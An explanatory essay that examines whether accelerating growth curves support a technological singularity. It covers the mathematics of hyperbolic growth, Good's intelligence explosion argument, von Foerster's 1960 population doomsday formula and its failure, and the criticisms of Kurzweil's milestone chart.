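# Growth curves as evidence for a technological singularity: the arguments and the criticisms

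## How a growth curve becomes an argument for a singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical future period in which technological change becomes too fast for people to follow. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word in print in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating progress that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge instead treated an intellect greater than any human one as the essential feature. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Anders Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the term.

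People who expect a singularity in von Neumann's sense, from accelerating progress, usually point to a graph of population, inventions, computing power, economic output or, more recently, what AI systems can do. People who expect one in Vinge's sense, from superhuman machines, make a causal argument that such machines could design still better ones. Writers often mix the two arguments, and much of the dispute is about whether the graphs support the causal one at all.

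### One equation and its curves

Let A be the size of whatever the graph shows. Most of the curves in this debate come from a single equation or a close relative of it:

dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the speed at which A grows. The constant k scales that speed, and the growth exponent p sets how strongly it depends on the size of A. Toby Ord (2026) describes the cases in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. With p = 0, growth is linear, so A gains the same amount every year. With p between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential; p = ½, for instance, makes A rise with the square of time. With p = 1, growth is exponential, with A = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting size, and the doubling time stays constant at about 0.69/k. With p above 1, growth is hyperbolic. The percentage growth rate rises as A rises, and A reaches infinity in the formula after a time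 1/((p − 1)kA₀^(p−1)). This finite-time singularity is a property of the formula, and the real world need not have one.

Suppose two quantities both start at 1 and take ten years to double for the first time. The exponential one reaches 2 after ten years, 4 after twenty, 8 after thirty and roughly 1,000 after a hundred, then grows a thousandfold again in the next hundred years. On an ordinary chart, the point where the line seems to turn from flat to steep depends on the chart's scale, so it doesn't mark a special year. Ed Felten's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (Princeton CITP), uses the example of a bank account that earns 1% a year. The balance doubles about every 70 years, without ever reaching a critical date.

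Now let the second quantity grow with p = 2. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the doublings take 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … years, and this endless sum comes to 20. The quantity stands at 20 after 19 years and at 200 after 19.9. More generally, if each doubling takes a fixed fraction f of the time of the previous one, the total is the first doubling time divided by (1 − f), and f equals 2^(1−p). Even p = 1.1, a hair above exponential, gives f of about 0.93 and a final date some 149 years off. A small difference in the exponent, of a size that rough data can easily hide, therefore decides whether there is a final date at all. (Doubling times can also shrink too slowly to have a finite sum, as with 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and so on, so superexponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps falling, does not always end in a finite-time singularity.)

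A ceiling K turns the exponential into a logistic curve, which has the shape of an S:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

While A is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the growth looks exponential. If the exponential example is given a ceiling of 1,000, it reaches 31 instead of 32 after fifty years and 506 instead of 1,024 after a hundred, and then it slows down. Someone with only the first fifty years of data would have little chance of telling the two curves apart.

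Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Sandberg compares growth formulas to theories of gravity, which also contain infinities but remain good theories until close to the point where they break down. That is a fair answer to the objection that infinity is impossible. But if the hyperbola stops holding before the date when it reaches infinity, the forecast depends on when it stops, and that can't be read from the formula.

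### What a straight line means

The same data can look unremarkable or alarming depending on a graph's axes, so the axes are the first thing to check.

| Growth | Doubling time | Final date in the formula | Straight line on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | lengthens | none | linear axes |
| Exponential | constant | none | semi-log axes |
| Hyperbolic | shrinks by a fixed fraction | yes | log-log axes, against the time left until the final date |
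| Logistic | constant at first, then lengthens | none | none of these |

A semi-log plot has a linear time axis and a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each equal step up multiplies the quantity by the same factor instead of adding the same amount. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, since ln A = ln A₀ + kt, and the slope k is the growth rate. A line that curves upward indicates superexponential growth, and one that flattens indicates that the percentage growth rate is falling, even if the quantity itself is still rising quickly.

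Log-log axes, where both scales are logarithmic, turn power laws into straight lines. They need more care because a logarithmic time axis has to count from some date, which the person drawing the graph chooses. To straighten a hyperbola, one must plot A against the years remaining until A becomes infinite, and so must choose that final year before drawing the line. If the axis instead counts years before the present, as in Ray Kurzweil's chart of evolutionary and technical milestones, a straight line may mean only that the chosen events are more closely spaced towards the present, whenever the present happens to be.

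A log-log plot of the speed of growth against size also shows the exponent directly. Taking logarithms of the growth equation gives log(dA/dt) = log k + p log A, so the plot is a straight line with slope p.

### The argument in steps

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find much the same chain of reasoning in Vinge, in Kurzweil and in recent books by AI executives. Laid out in order, it runs:

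1. Some quantity has grown at an accelerating pace.
2. The pattern will continue.
3. The quantity stands for technology as a whole, or for intelligence.
4. So an explosion in technology or intelligence is coming, and soon.

The historian Henry Adams took all four steps before there were electronic computers. As Fisher and Severini recount, he began in 1904 with the rate at which coal output doubled, derived a general law of acceleration from it, and later extended the law to thought itself. In 1909 he concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, but progress, though fast, was still finite when that year ended.

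Objections to step 1 concern the data and the word "accelerating". David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, distinguishes absolute growth, the amount a quantity gains, from relative growth, the percentage it gains. Exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense, and it can be very slow. At 2% a year, a thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years. Showing that growth is exponential is therefore well short of what step 4 needs. Felten goes further, claiming that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. In a comment under his post, Paul Christiano objected that almost every measure of human output has done so over the long run, and that population growth rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. On that evidence, Felten's claim is too strong.

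Other data sets are less trustworthy. Sandberg describes a formula that Gerald Hawkins fitted to five data points to date great shifts in human thinking, in which each interval is a quarter of the one before. It places shifts in 1543 and 1926, the next ones in 2021 and 2045, and an infinite number of them before the end of 2053. Sandberg also criticizes lists of turning points because people remember recent events better and find them more dramatic, which by itself makes history seem to speed up.

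The logistic curve is relevant to step 2. The forecaster Theodore Modis argues that anything growing under competition has a natural limit, and that apparent exponentials are therefore the lower halves of S-curves. He may be right in general, but the early part of a curve is a poor guide to where its limit is, or to whether it has one. Fisher and Severini report that in 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%; in the United States it has since reached about 92%.

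Against step 3, Thorstad points to hardware. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become some 33 million times more intelligent, and he wants to know what sense of "intelligent" would make that true. He also cites a 2022 survey in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. The chess case is weaker than it looks. Ord notes that the Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, is itself a logarithm, so the same history is exponential if one counts the odds of beating a fixed opponent. But this is awkward for the advocate too. If nothing settles which scale is the natural one, "exponential" describes the scale as much as the machine. (A finite-time singularity is sturdier here, since a quantity that goes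 to infinity on some date takes its logarithm with it.)

The inference to step 4 goes beyond the historical data. Human researchers produced nearly all of the growth on the graphs, so the graphs don't show whether machines that took over the research would speed it up. For this reason, Sandberg thinks historical curves are probably not evidence for or against an explosion of machine intelligence. Sceptics therefore can't use smooth growth in the past to prove that future growth will be smooth.

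### Good's argument from a cause

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had made this argument in earlier years, gave its best-known version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). If a machine far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity, it could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines could design still better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". The term now covers any rapid progress in AI that comes from AI systems improving AI, with each generation speeding up the next.

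This argument does not rely on past trends. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) describes an earlier version, in which engineers first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the cost, and then one with that of a baby Newton for a little more money. They educate this last machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper successor. Good used "explosive" to mean only that progress would be far faster than in any science before, not that it would become infinite. He also considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that it did not.

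Good did offer dates, 1978 in the earlier essay and, in 1965, more likely than not before the end of the century. Both guesses were wrong, but they don't refute his claim that an explosion would follow if such a machine were built, because that claim doesn't depend on a date. For the same reason, it can't be used to predict when the explosion would happen.

The argument leaves open how much each generation improves on the last, and how fast. If one machine adds 10 points to some measure of ability, its successor 5 and the next 2.5, the process can go on forever without the total gain exceeding 20 points. In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers (2010) defends the view that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is the gap between what the computing pioneer Alan Turing designed and what an average person could. Thorstad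 replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, and that good ideas get harder to find no matter who is looking.

The growth equation can express this disagreement. Ord retells a simple example that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave in 1985. With a fixed group of researchers, computer speed, A, grows exponentially, dA/dt = kA. If the researchers are themselves programs, they work A times as fast, and the equation becomes dA/dt = kA². If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then half a year, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This model gives a cause for the shrinking doubling times, which a curve fitted to historical data does not. Its weak point is the assumption that each doubling needs the same amount of research. Doublings of chip performance have needed more and more. If the requirement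 rises fast enough, the exponent on A, p, falls to 1 or below, and speed no longer becomes infinite at a finite date.

### Three schools, and the speed of takeoff

Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted these ideas into three groups in *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), an essay for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He gave each group a modest core claim and a strong one.

- **Accelerating change.** Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. The strong claim is that it follows smooth curves, typically exponential, from which one can predict the arrival of new inventions with fair precision.
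- **Event horizon.** Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind. On the strong version, nobody can predict that future at all, because foreseeing the choices of a smarter mind takes a mind at least as smart.
- **Intelligence explosion.** Minds that can improve minds close a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like fission in a critical mass of uranium, and carries AI far past human level before physical limits intervene.

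Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that the future stays predictable and that the new minds do not change the pace of improvement.

Nor does accelerating change entail an intelligence explosion. Technology could speed up for centuries through more people, more money and better tools without AI ever contributing enough to its own design to set off a chain reaction. *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, an online forum post, accepts accelerating change but rejects an intelligence explosion, on the ground that the energy needs of ordinary computers would hold self-improvement back. Commenters found serious faults in the physics, but the two views are consistent with each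 other. An intelligence explosion also doesn't require accelerating change, since progress could be steady, or even slowing, until AI contributes enough to its own design to start one. Sandberg describes a simpler case in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line and still startles everyone, because the range between a dull person and a brilliant one is narrow and the line crosses it quickly.

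Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability at research to far beyond it. Thorstad reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it lasts months or years. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. People can believe in an intelligence explosion without accepting such a timetable. According to the explainer *What are the differences between a singularity…*, Christiano thinks an explosion is very likely but expects a slow takeoff.

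The argument depends partly on which feedback loop drives the growth. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes AI that improves software, AI that improves chip technology and AI that expands chip production. A loop that runs through software alone is delayed by the time it takes to train the next model, and one that runs through production by the time it takes to build new factories.

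## The population curve that was to reach infinity on 13 November 2026

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published a formula by which the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois who studied self-regulating systems, worked it out with two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. The forecast, whose date has now passed, is one of the few predictions of a finite-time singularity to have had an exact date, a close fit to the past and, later, a respectable theory of why the fit should hold.

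### A formula from 24 estimates

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) starts from the populations that biologists usually study, such as fruit flies in a milk bottle. As the flies multiply they compete for food, their growth rate falls, and their number follows a logistic curve. The paper suggests that people may be different because they communicate. They can form coalitions until humanity plays against nature as a single player, and a bigger coalition may play better. The percentage growth rate would then rise with the number of people, N, instead of falling. *Doomsday* assumes that it rises as some power of N and estimates that power from the data.

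Their data were 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, out of works such as the *Encyclopedia Americana* and the *World Almanac*. They dropped figures that seemed merely to repeat another source, left 1958 out of the calculation, and chose the curve with the smallest total of squared errors:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the calendar year. Since the exponent 0.99 is almost 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. In the growth equation dN/dt = kN^p, this corresponds to a growth exponent p of 2.01, so each doubling takes about half the remaining time. The paper prints 0.445 instead of a half, but this appears to be a slip, since its own formula gives 0.50. The population estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve.

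The final date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, or roughly mid-2021 to mid-2032. Even without that margin, a year written to two decimals fixes a date only to within about four days. 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told *Newsweek* that the exact date was a joke and that the science doesn't support it (Gibbs 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*).

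To support the date, the authors calculated how well earlier rulers could have predicted it from the population figures of their own day. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30, and by 1960 the error was down to about ten years. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the pattern could have been stable up to 1960 and still not hold for the next 66 years. The authors also ran the formula backwards, for fun, and found that the first human being would have lived some 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They explained that the formula assumes people who communicate, an assumption that loses its meaning in the distant past, so they knew that the curve depended on a cause and would fail without it.

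### The formula against the counts

The world population was 3.02 billion in 1960, according to World Bank figures on Trading Economics, and the mathematician Sarah Hart writes in *News just in* (2026) that it reached 4 billion in 1974. The comparison below also uses rounded United Nations estimates for 1990 and 2020.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
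| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8% too low |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 12% too low |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% too low |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | more than three times too high |

The equation predicted population well for thirty years. It was more accurate than most demographers' projections through the 1970s and 1980s, according to bdnews24's *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026), which summarizes a report in *The Independent*. The historian Alan MacEachern, writing in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), says population began to fall behind the forecast around 1993.

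The growth rates fit much less well than the totals. The formula's rate is 0.99 divided by the years left, or about 1.6% in 1963. Real growth peaked that year at 2.28%, according to Statistics Times' *World population*. By 1990 the formula's rate was 2.7%, while the world added some 94 million people, or about 1.8%. By 2020 the formula's rate was 14%, and real growth had dropped below 1%, according to *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026). The population therefore pulled ahead of the curve in the 1960s, and the gap began to narrow during the 1970s. The two crossed in the first half of the 1990s, so the formula's totals were most accurate when its growth rate was already far too high.

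This also explains why people give different dates for the failure. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) says that the model tracked population closely until the late 1970s, but that the link between population size and growth rate began to weaken in the mid-1960s. The doubling times also show the failure. Hart points out that the population grew from 2 to 4 billion in 48 years, and from 4 to 8 billion in another 48. The formula gives about 51 years for a doubling that starts in 1926, which is close, but only 27 for one that starts in 1974.

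The birth rate in 1960 puts a rough limit on how long the curve could have lasted. Hart gives that rate as 32 per 1,000 people a year, which would have produced growth of 3.2% a year if nobody had died. The formula requires faster growth than that from about 1996 onwards, so the hyperbola could have continued only if women had children faster than they did in 1960. On the last day before the singularity, the formula gives some 60 trillion people, with about two square metres of land each.

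### Kremer's loop

Von Foerster and his students had only sketched a cause. The economist Michael Kremer gave a fuller explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) by combining two older ideas, both stated in Collins (2013), *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*. One is that more people have more ideas. The other is Thomas Malthus's view that population grows until it has used up any extra food.

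Let T be the level of technology and N the population. Because land is fixed, food per person falls as the population grows, and it can be written as T/N^b, with b between 0 and 1. When people have more food than they need to survive, they have more surviving children, and the population grows until food per person returns to the subsistence level. A 1% improvement in technology therefore eventually supports 1/b % more people at the same standard of living.

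Where does the technology come from? An idea is what economists call nonrival, because one farmer's use of a better plough design doesn't stop a million others from using it. If each person is equally likely to think of an improvement, and everyone can copy it, technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population, gN. Putting the two steps together gives

dN/dt = (g/b)N²

The growth exponent is 2, the same as in Solomonoff's example of researchers who are themselves programs, and very close to the 2.01 that von Foerster and colleagues had found by fitting. The exponent is again lower if ideas become harder to find, but it stays above 1 unless the difficulty rises as fast as the population.

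Kremer tested the theory on a population series that goes back to one million BC, and found that the growth rate was roughly proportional to population up to 1950. But going by the figures in DeLong (1998), which uses Kremer's series, growth fell from an average of about 0.12% a year in the last millennium BC to 0.04% in the first millennium AD, even though there were more people. It then rose as the theory predicts, to 0.09% between 1000 and 1500, 0.21% between 1500 and 1750, and 0.5% over the next hundred years.

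The ancient figures are also uncertain. DeLong gives 170 million people for the year 1, where the 1960 formula gives 95 million. The 7% deviation in the *Science* paper therefore measures how well the curve matches the reference books of the day, and the true error for early centuries could be several times larger. The later series provide little independent confirmation. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that Angus Maddison, whose figures economists use widely, relies heavily on a single earlier compilation for everything before 1500. TechSpot adds that estimates of early populations rest partly on assumptions about technology and land use. Testing the theory against such estimates is nearly circular, since in the theory technology determines population.

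Kremer's other test avoids much of this trouble because it compares places instead of dates. When the last ice age ended, about 12,000 years ago, rising seas separated groups of people who had broadly similar technology. The largest group lived in Africa, Europe and Asia, followed by those in the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania, and Flinders Island, a small island between Tasmania and the mainland. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster, and by about 1500 they had. Eurasia was ahead of the Americas, which had farming and cities. Australians lived mainly by hunting and gathering, Tasmanians did so with fewer kinds of tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* quotes Kremer's conclusion that theories in which technological change is independent of population have difficulty explaining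 such facts.

This is better evidence of causation than any curve fitted to world population totals, although it comes from only five cases. The regions also differed in ways other than size, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate.

### The link that broke

The loop depends on extra food or income leading to extra people. For most of history it did, but in the second half of the twentieth century that link broke. The rest of the loop kept working. Technology continued to improve, and DeGeurin (2026) observes in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* that the *Science* paper was right that human ingenuity would keep the world mostly fed. But richer people had fewer children. The average woman had about five in the 1950s, according to Stanford GSB, and UN figures in IISD's *Global population to peak this century* put the number at 3.3 in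 1990 and about 2.3 now. The UN expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

One explanation is that parents have fewer children so that they can give each one more schooling. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Demographic winter is coming* describes a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in which fertility falls as education rises. It also describes research which found that a country's birth rate is more likely to fall after its neighbours' birth rates have fallen. If this explanation is right, the feedback loop between population and technology undermined itself, because the technology that had allowed more people to live also made education worth paying for, which led parents to have fewer children. Kremer wrote thirty years after population growth peaked, and in the fuller version of his model growth slows once incomes are high enough.

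Recent figures count heavily against the simple version of the theory. According to TechSpot, adding UN data up to 2023 weakens the positive association between population and growth. These data cover a tiny part of the million-year record, but they include the largest populations, for which the theory predicts the fastest growth.

Greater wealth no longer leads parents to have more children, but some writers have asked whether machines could take the place of the additional people. In an essay recorded for the SSC Podcast (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that AI might restore the feedback loop, because wealth could still buy more machines that have ideas. Hyperbolic fits to economic output raise the same possibility. The population data cannot confirm it, because people had all the ideas that contributed to past population growth.

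### Warning, joke or forecast

As the date approached, *Science* published Javier Birchenall's retrospective *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark* (2026), which covered the model's early successes and eventual failure. Luis Rocha, who knew von Foerster and had discussed the original paper with him, objected in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026) that this took the forecast too seriously. He argues that von Foerster and his coauthors expected some limit to stop the growth and wanted people to act before the planet's finite resources stopped it. On his reading, their paper even warned against extrapolation, because a system that regulates itself won't go on repeating its past.

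Much in the paper supports him. Its subtitle says that population will approach infinity only "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". Its last page calls for a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, and proposes cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. Cohen's complaint in *Newsweek* that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children" is therefore true of the equation but unfair to the paper. The birth rate has since fallen by about half, though mostly without the laws and taxes on large families that the paper lists among the proposals of its time.

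Other passages are harder to read as a joke. Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, and that technology would, "with considerable confidence", keep people fed for at least three more generations. They thought a peoplo-stat would be extraordinarily difficult to set up, which sounds more like a warning than an expectation that a limit would appear. They also defended their sums when mathematicians and demographers attacked the work in the letters pages (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961, *Doomsday*). MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found in von Foerster's papers that he once wrote a withering reply to a letter in *Science*, learned at the last moment that the letter was a joke, and hurried to revise his answer. MacEachern doubts that von Foerster and his colleagues believed in the end of the world, but doesn't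 think their intention can be fully recovered. Some readers certainly took the argument seriously. According to bdnews24, it came up before a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 and in a US Supreme Court abortion case in 1971.

Rocha defends the authors more successfully than the curve. The subtitle is still correct as a conditional statement, because a population that had kept growing in the old way would have exploded. But predicting a singularity from such a curve also requires the condition to hold, and a good fit, even with a plausible cause behind it, lasts only as long as the cause does. Here the cause began to fail within about five years of publication. The population did not drop below the curve until the 1990s, but anyone watching the growth rate and the number of children per woman could have seen this coming well before then.

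## Kurzweil's chart of evolutionary and technical milestones

The best-known chart of accelerating change in general is based only on a selection of important events and the time between them, rather than on something people can count, such as population. The inventor Ray Kurzweil published it as "Countdown to Singularity" in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he used it to argue that biological evolution and human technology form a single accelerating process.

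### How Kurzweil built the chart

Each point on the chart stands for an event, such as the appearance of mammals or the invention of printing. The horizontal axis gives the event's age in years before the present, and the vertical axis gives the number of years until the next event on the list. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line. They run from the origin of life through the Cambrian explosion (a burst of new animal body plans more than 500 million years ago), primates, stone tools, agriculture and the industrial revolution to the personal computer. Two billion years passed between the origin of life and the next event, cells with a nucleus, but only fourteen between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

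Kurzweil concedes that this list reflects his own view of what mattered. To show that the line doesn't depend on his choices, he also plots fifteen lists together, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, whose "cosmic calendar" scales the history of the universe to one year. The lists differ in their dates and in what they include, so the line becomes a thick band, but it has the same slope. Another chart shows 28 "canonical milestones", clusters of events that Theodore Modis, the advocate of S-curves, derived from thirteen of the lists.

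### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil explains the line with a "law of accelerating returns". In his account, evolution creates a capability and then uses it to create the next one. DNA led to brains, brains led to technology, and technology will lead to minds better than ours. Fisher and Severini describe his answer to the objection that growth levels off. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but holds that its successor builds on it and climbs more steeply, so the successive curves add up to exponential growth. He extends the law back to the first atoms and forward to a universe full of intelligence, which he calls the universe's destiny.

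Feedback of this kind is plausible for computers, since engineers use them to design better ones, but it is harder to explain how the arrival of mammals would have made primates appear sooner. Fitting one line through biological and technical milestones doesn't show that the same mechanism produced both.

Kurzweil infers from the chart that the acceleration has been continual and that it passed smoothly from biology to technology. He says that the rate of "paradigm shifts", or changes in basic technical approach, now doubles every decade. He therefore predicted that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He seems to have counted 20 years' worth of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second and so on up to 10,240 in the tenth, for a total of 20,460.

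### A line that points at the present

Suppose people remember fewer events the further back they look, and they list events from 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and so on towards the present.

| Age of the event, years | Years until the next event | Date, if someone draws the chart in 2000 | Date, if someone draws it in 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 1000 | 500 |
| 500 | 250 | 1500 | 1000 |
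| 250 | 125 | 1750 | 1250 |
| 125 | 62.5 | 1875 | 1375 |

The gap between each event and the next is always half the event's age. Therefore log(gap) = log(age) − log 2, and the points form a straight line with slope 1. Both the gap and the age shrink to zero at the present. A chronicler in 1500 who remembered the past in the same way would have listed other events, drawn the same line, and concluded that history was reaching a climax in 1500.

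Kurzweil's two examples fit this pattern. Sagan's list puts the origin of life 4 billion years ago, and the gap to the next event is 2 billion years, half of that. A personal computer from the mid-1970s was about 30 years old when the book came out, and the gap to the next event is 14 years, again about half.

Fractions other than a half also give a straight line. If a list has two evenly spread events for every tenfold step back in time, the gap is 68% of the age, and if it has three, the gap is 54%. The difference would be too small to notice on a chart that covers nine such steps. A straight line of this kind means that the list has about as many entries between 100 and 1,000 years ago as between 100 million and a billion. Events spaced a century apart would give a flat line instead. A list could have this pattern either because history sped up or because people kept fewer of the old events.

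Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, thinks the second explanation may be enough. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), he listed his own milestones, from the spread of modern humans out of Africa to the personal computer. Each interval is half as long as the last, and the milestones converge around 2040. He told readers to be skeptical of the list because he was born in 1963 and wanted to see the convergence, so he might have picked out the patterns that suited him.

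Schmidhuber also imagines a historian in 1525 who lists the printing press in Europe, around 1444, the rediscovery of America 48 years later, and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, to 12 years, 6, 3 and so on, history would converge in 1540. He suggests that societies may give equal space in their memories and history books to ever longer periods, so that the time from two to four lifetimes ago gets about as much as the time from four to eight. Dividing the past this way would produce the table above.

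Kurzweil's chart would look much the same whether or not history had sped up, but there is other evidence that it has. Kurzweil points out that 50,000 years ago, technology changed little over a thousand years, and our forgetting older developments is unlikely to explain all of the difference from today. The population figures also show a real long-run acceleration, at least until the 1960s.

Kurzweil's chart would look much the same for almost any final date. If history were converging on 2045, and the gap between each event and the next were half of the time left until then, an event 4,000 years old on a chart from 2005 would have a gap of 2,020 years. If the final date were 2005 instead, the gap would be 2,000 years, a difference of about 1%. The difference would be large only for events from the past century or so, and would reach a factor of two for an event 40 years old. The billions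 of years before that therefore contain almost no information about when a singularity might happen. Any estimate of the date depends on the last few points, whose importance is the hardest to judge.

### Which events count

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter calls Kurzweil "a master of producing exponential, double exponential, and singular plots", but warns readers to be wary of how Kurzweil selected the data.

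How a chart groups events affects its trend as much as which events it includes. Kurzweil's chart treats cells with a nucleus and multicellular organisms as one event, though the *Britannica* list puts 1.4 billion years between them. It counts the computer, the personal computer and the Web separately, though all three arrived within about fifty years. Merging these three into a single computer revolution would leave no major event after the 1940s, and the recent acceleration would disappear.

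The logarithmic axis also hides long stretches in which milestones did not come faster. In the *Britannica* list, which Modis reproduces in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), plants colonized the land 420 million years ago and a mass extinction occurred 66 million years ago. The gaps between successive events in that period are 50, 10, 20, 60, 50, 30, 60 and 74 million years. These roughly 350 million years without acceleration take up less than one tenfold step on Kurzweil's chart.

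Kurzweil answers the charge that he chose convenient events by citing fifteen lists, made by people with different purposes, that all show the same trend. This does rule out the suspicion that he invented the pattern, since most of the compilers wanted only to put the history of life or of the universe in order and had no singularity in mind. But Schmidhuber's objection applies to all fifteen lists, because they are all modern and would share a bias towards recent events.

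The fifteen lists are also less independent than they appear. Two are Modis's own, and he had already collected most of the others for his 2002 paper. He says the other twelve lists in that paper influenced his, and he supplied the exact dates for several of them, including Sagan's and the museum's. He added his own list partly because the others neglected the twentieth century. Only Sagan's covered it, and its calendar format made the recent dates imprecise. The *Britannica* list stops at the first modern humans, 100,000 years ago, and the museum's stops at Columbus. So the lists agree about the distant past but offer little to compare for the last hundred years, where the final date would show up.

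Modis's canonical milestones don't add much independent support either. Modis sorted 302 dates into time buckets that grow longer by a constant factor going back in time, chose the bucket size so that each would hold one cluster, and took one date from each cluster. Taking one date per bucket largely guarantees regular spacing on a logarithmic axis, although Modis argues that the clusters are real and that the buckets merely reveal them.

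### Extending the line

Kevin Drum, who blogged for the *Washington Monthly*, noticed in 2005 that the chart stopped about 30 years before the book came out. When he extended the line to the previous month, it implied that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart, and he asked why they weren't. He nonetheless thought Kurzweil was right about intelligent machines and found the hardware trends "pretty indisputable".

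Drum's figure of one week is arbitrary, because it depends on where he stopped extending the line. If the gap to the next event is always about half an event's age, an event two weeks old has a gap of one week, and an event two hours old has a gap of one hour. His main point was that Kurzweil had no reason to end the line where he did, and that extending it a little further gives absurd results.

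Kurzweil replied by email, and Drum printed the answer. Kurzweil wrote that extending a log-log plot isn't valid, and that a logarithmic axis of years before the present cannot extend into the future. He meant the chart to show only that the process had accelerated in the past. To make a forecast, he said, a forecaster should plot time on a linear axis and the quantity on a logarithmic one, then check that the technology won't run into a limit. He had done this elsewhere in the book, with a chart of how quickly people adopted the telephone, television, mobile phones and other means of communication.

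He is right about the axes, but his answer removes most of the chart's value. If nobody may extend the line, it can't support a forecast, despite the chart's title, "Countdown to Singularity". The line also doesn't match the exponential growth that Kurzweil forecasts. If the gap between each milestone and the next is half the earlier one's age, the pace took 500 years to double between 1,000 and 500 years ago, but only 50 years between 100 and 50 years ago. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the pace becomes infinite on the date the chart is drawn. A pace that doubled every decade would have been about a thousand times slower a century ago and about a million times slower two centuries ago. Kurzweil says only that the doubling time is a decade "right now", but his forecast of 20,000 years of progress requires it to stay at a decade until 2100, and the milestones give no reason to expect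 that.

### Always near

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, reprinted Drum's version of the chart in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006) and compared the singularity to a mirage that moves with the observer. If Benjamin Franklin had made such a chart in 1800, Kelly wrote, it would have shown a singularity in 1800. Switching to linear axes doesn't solve the problem, because extending an exponential curve by ten years and rescaling the graph makes the part that looked vertical look flat.

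Kelly overstates the case when he says that any log-log graph shows a singularity at the present, since a graph of regularly spaced events doesn't. He is right about exponential growth, and his argument counts against Kurzweil's statement in the book that progress was reaching the "knee of the curve", where growth turns explosive. The argument doesn't work against a true hyperbola, which reaches infinity at the same date however one rescales the graph. Von Foerster's population formula, for example, gives a date of about 2026 no matter when it is plotted.

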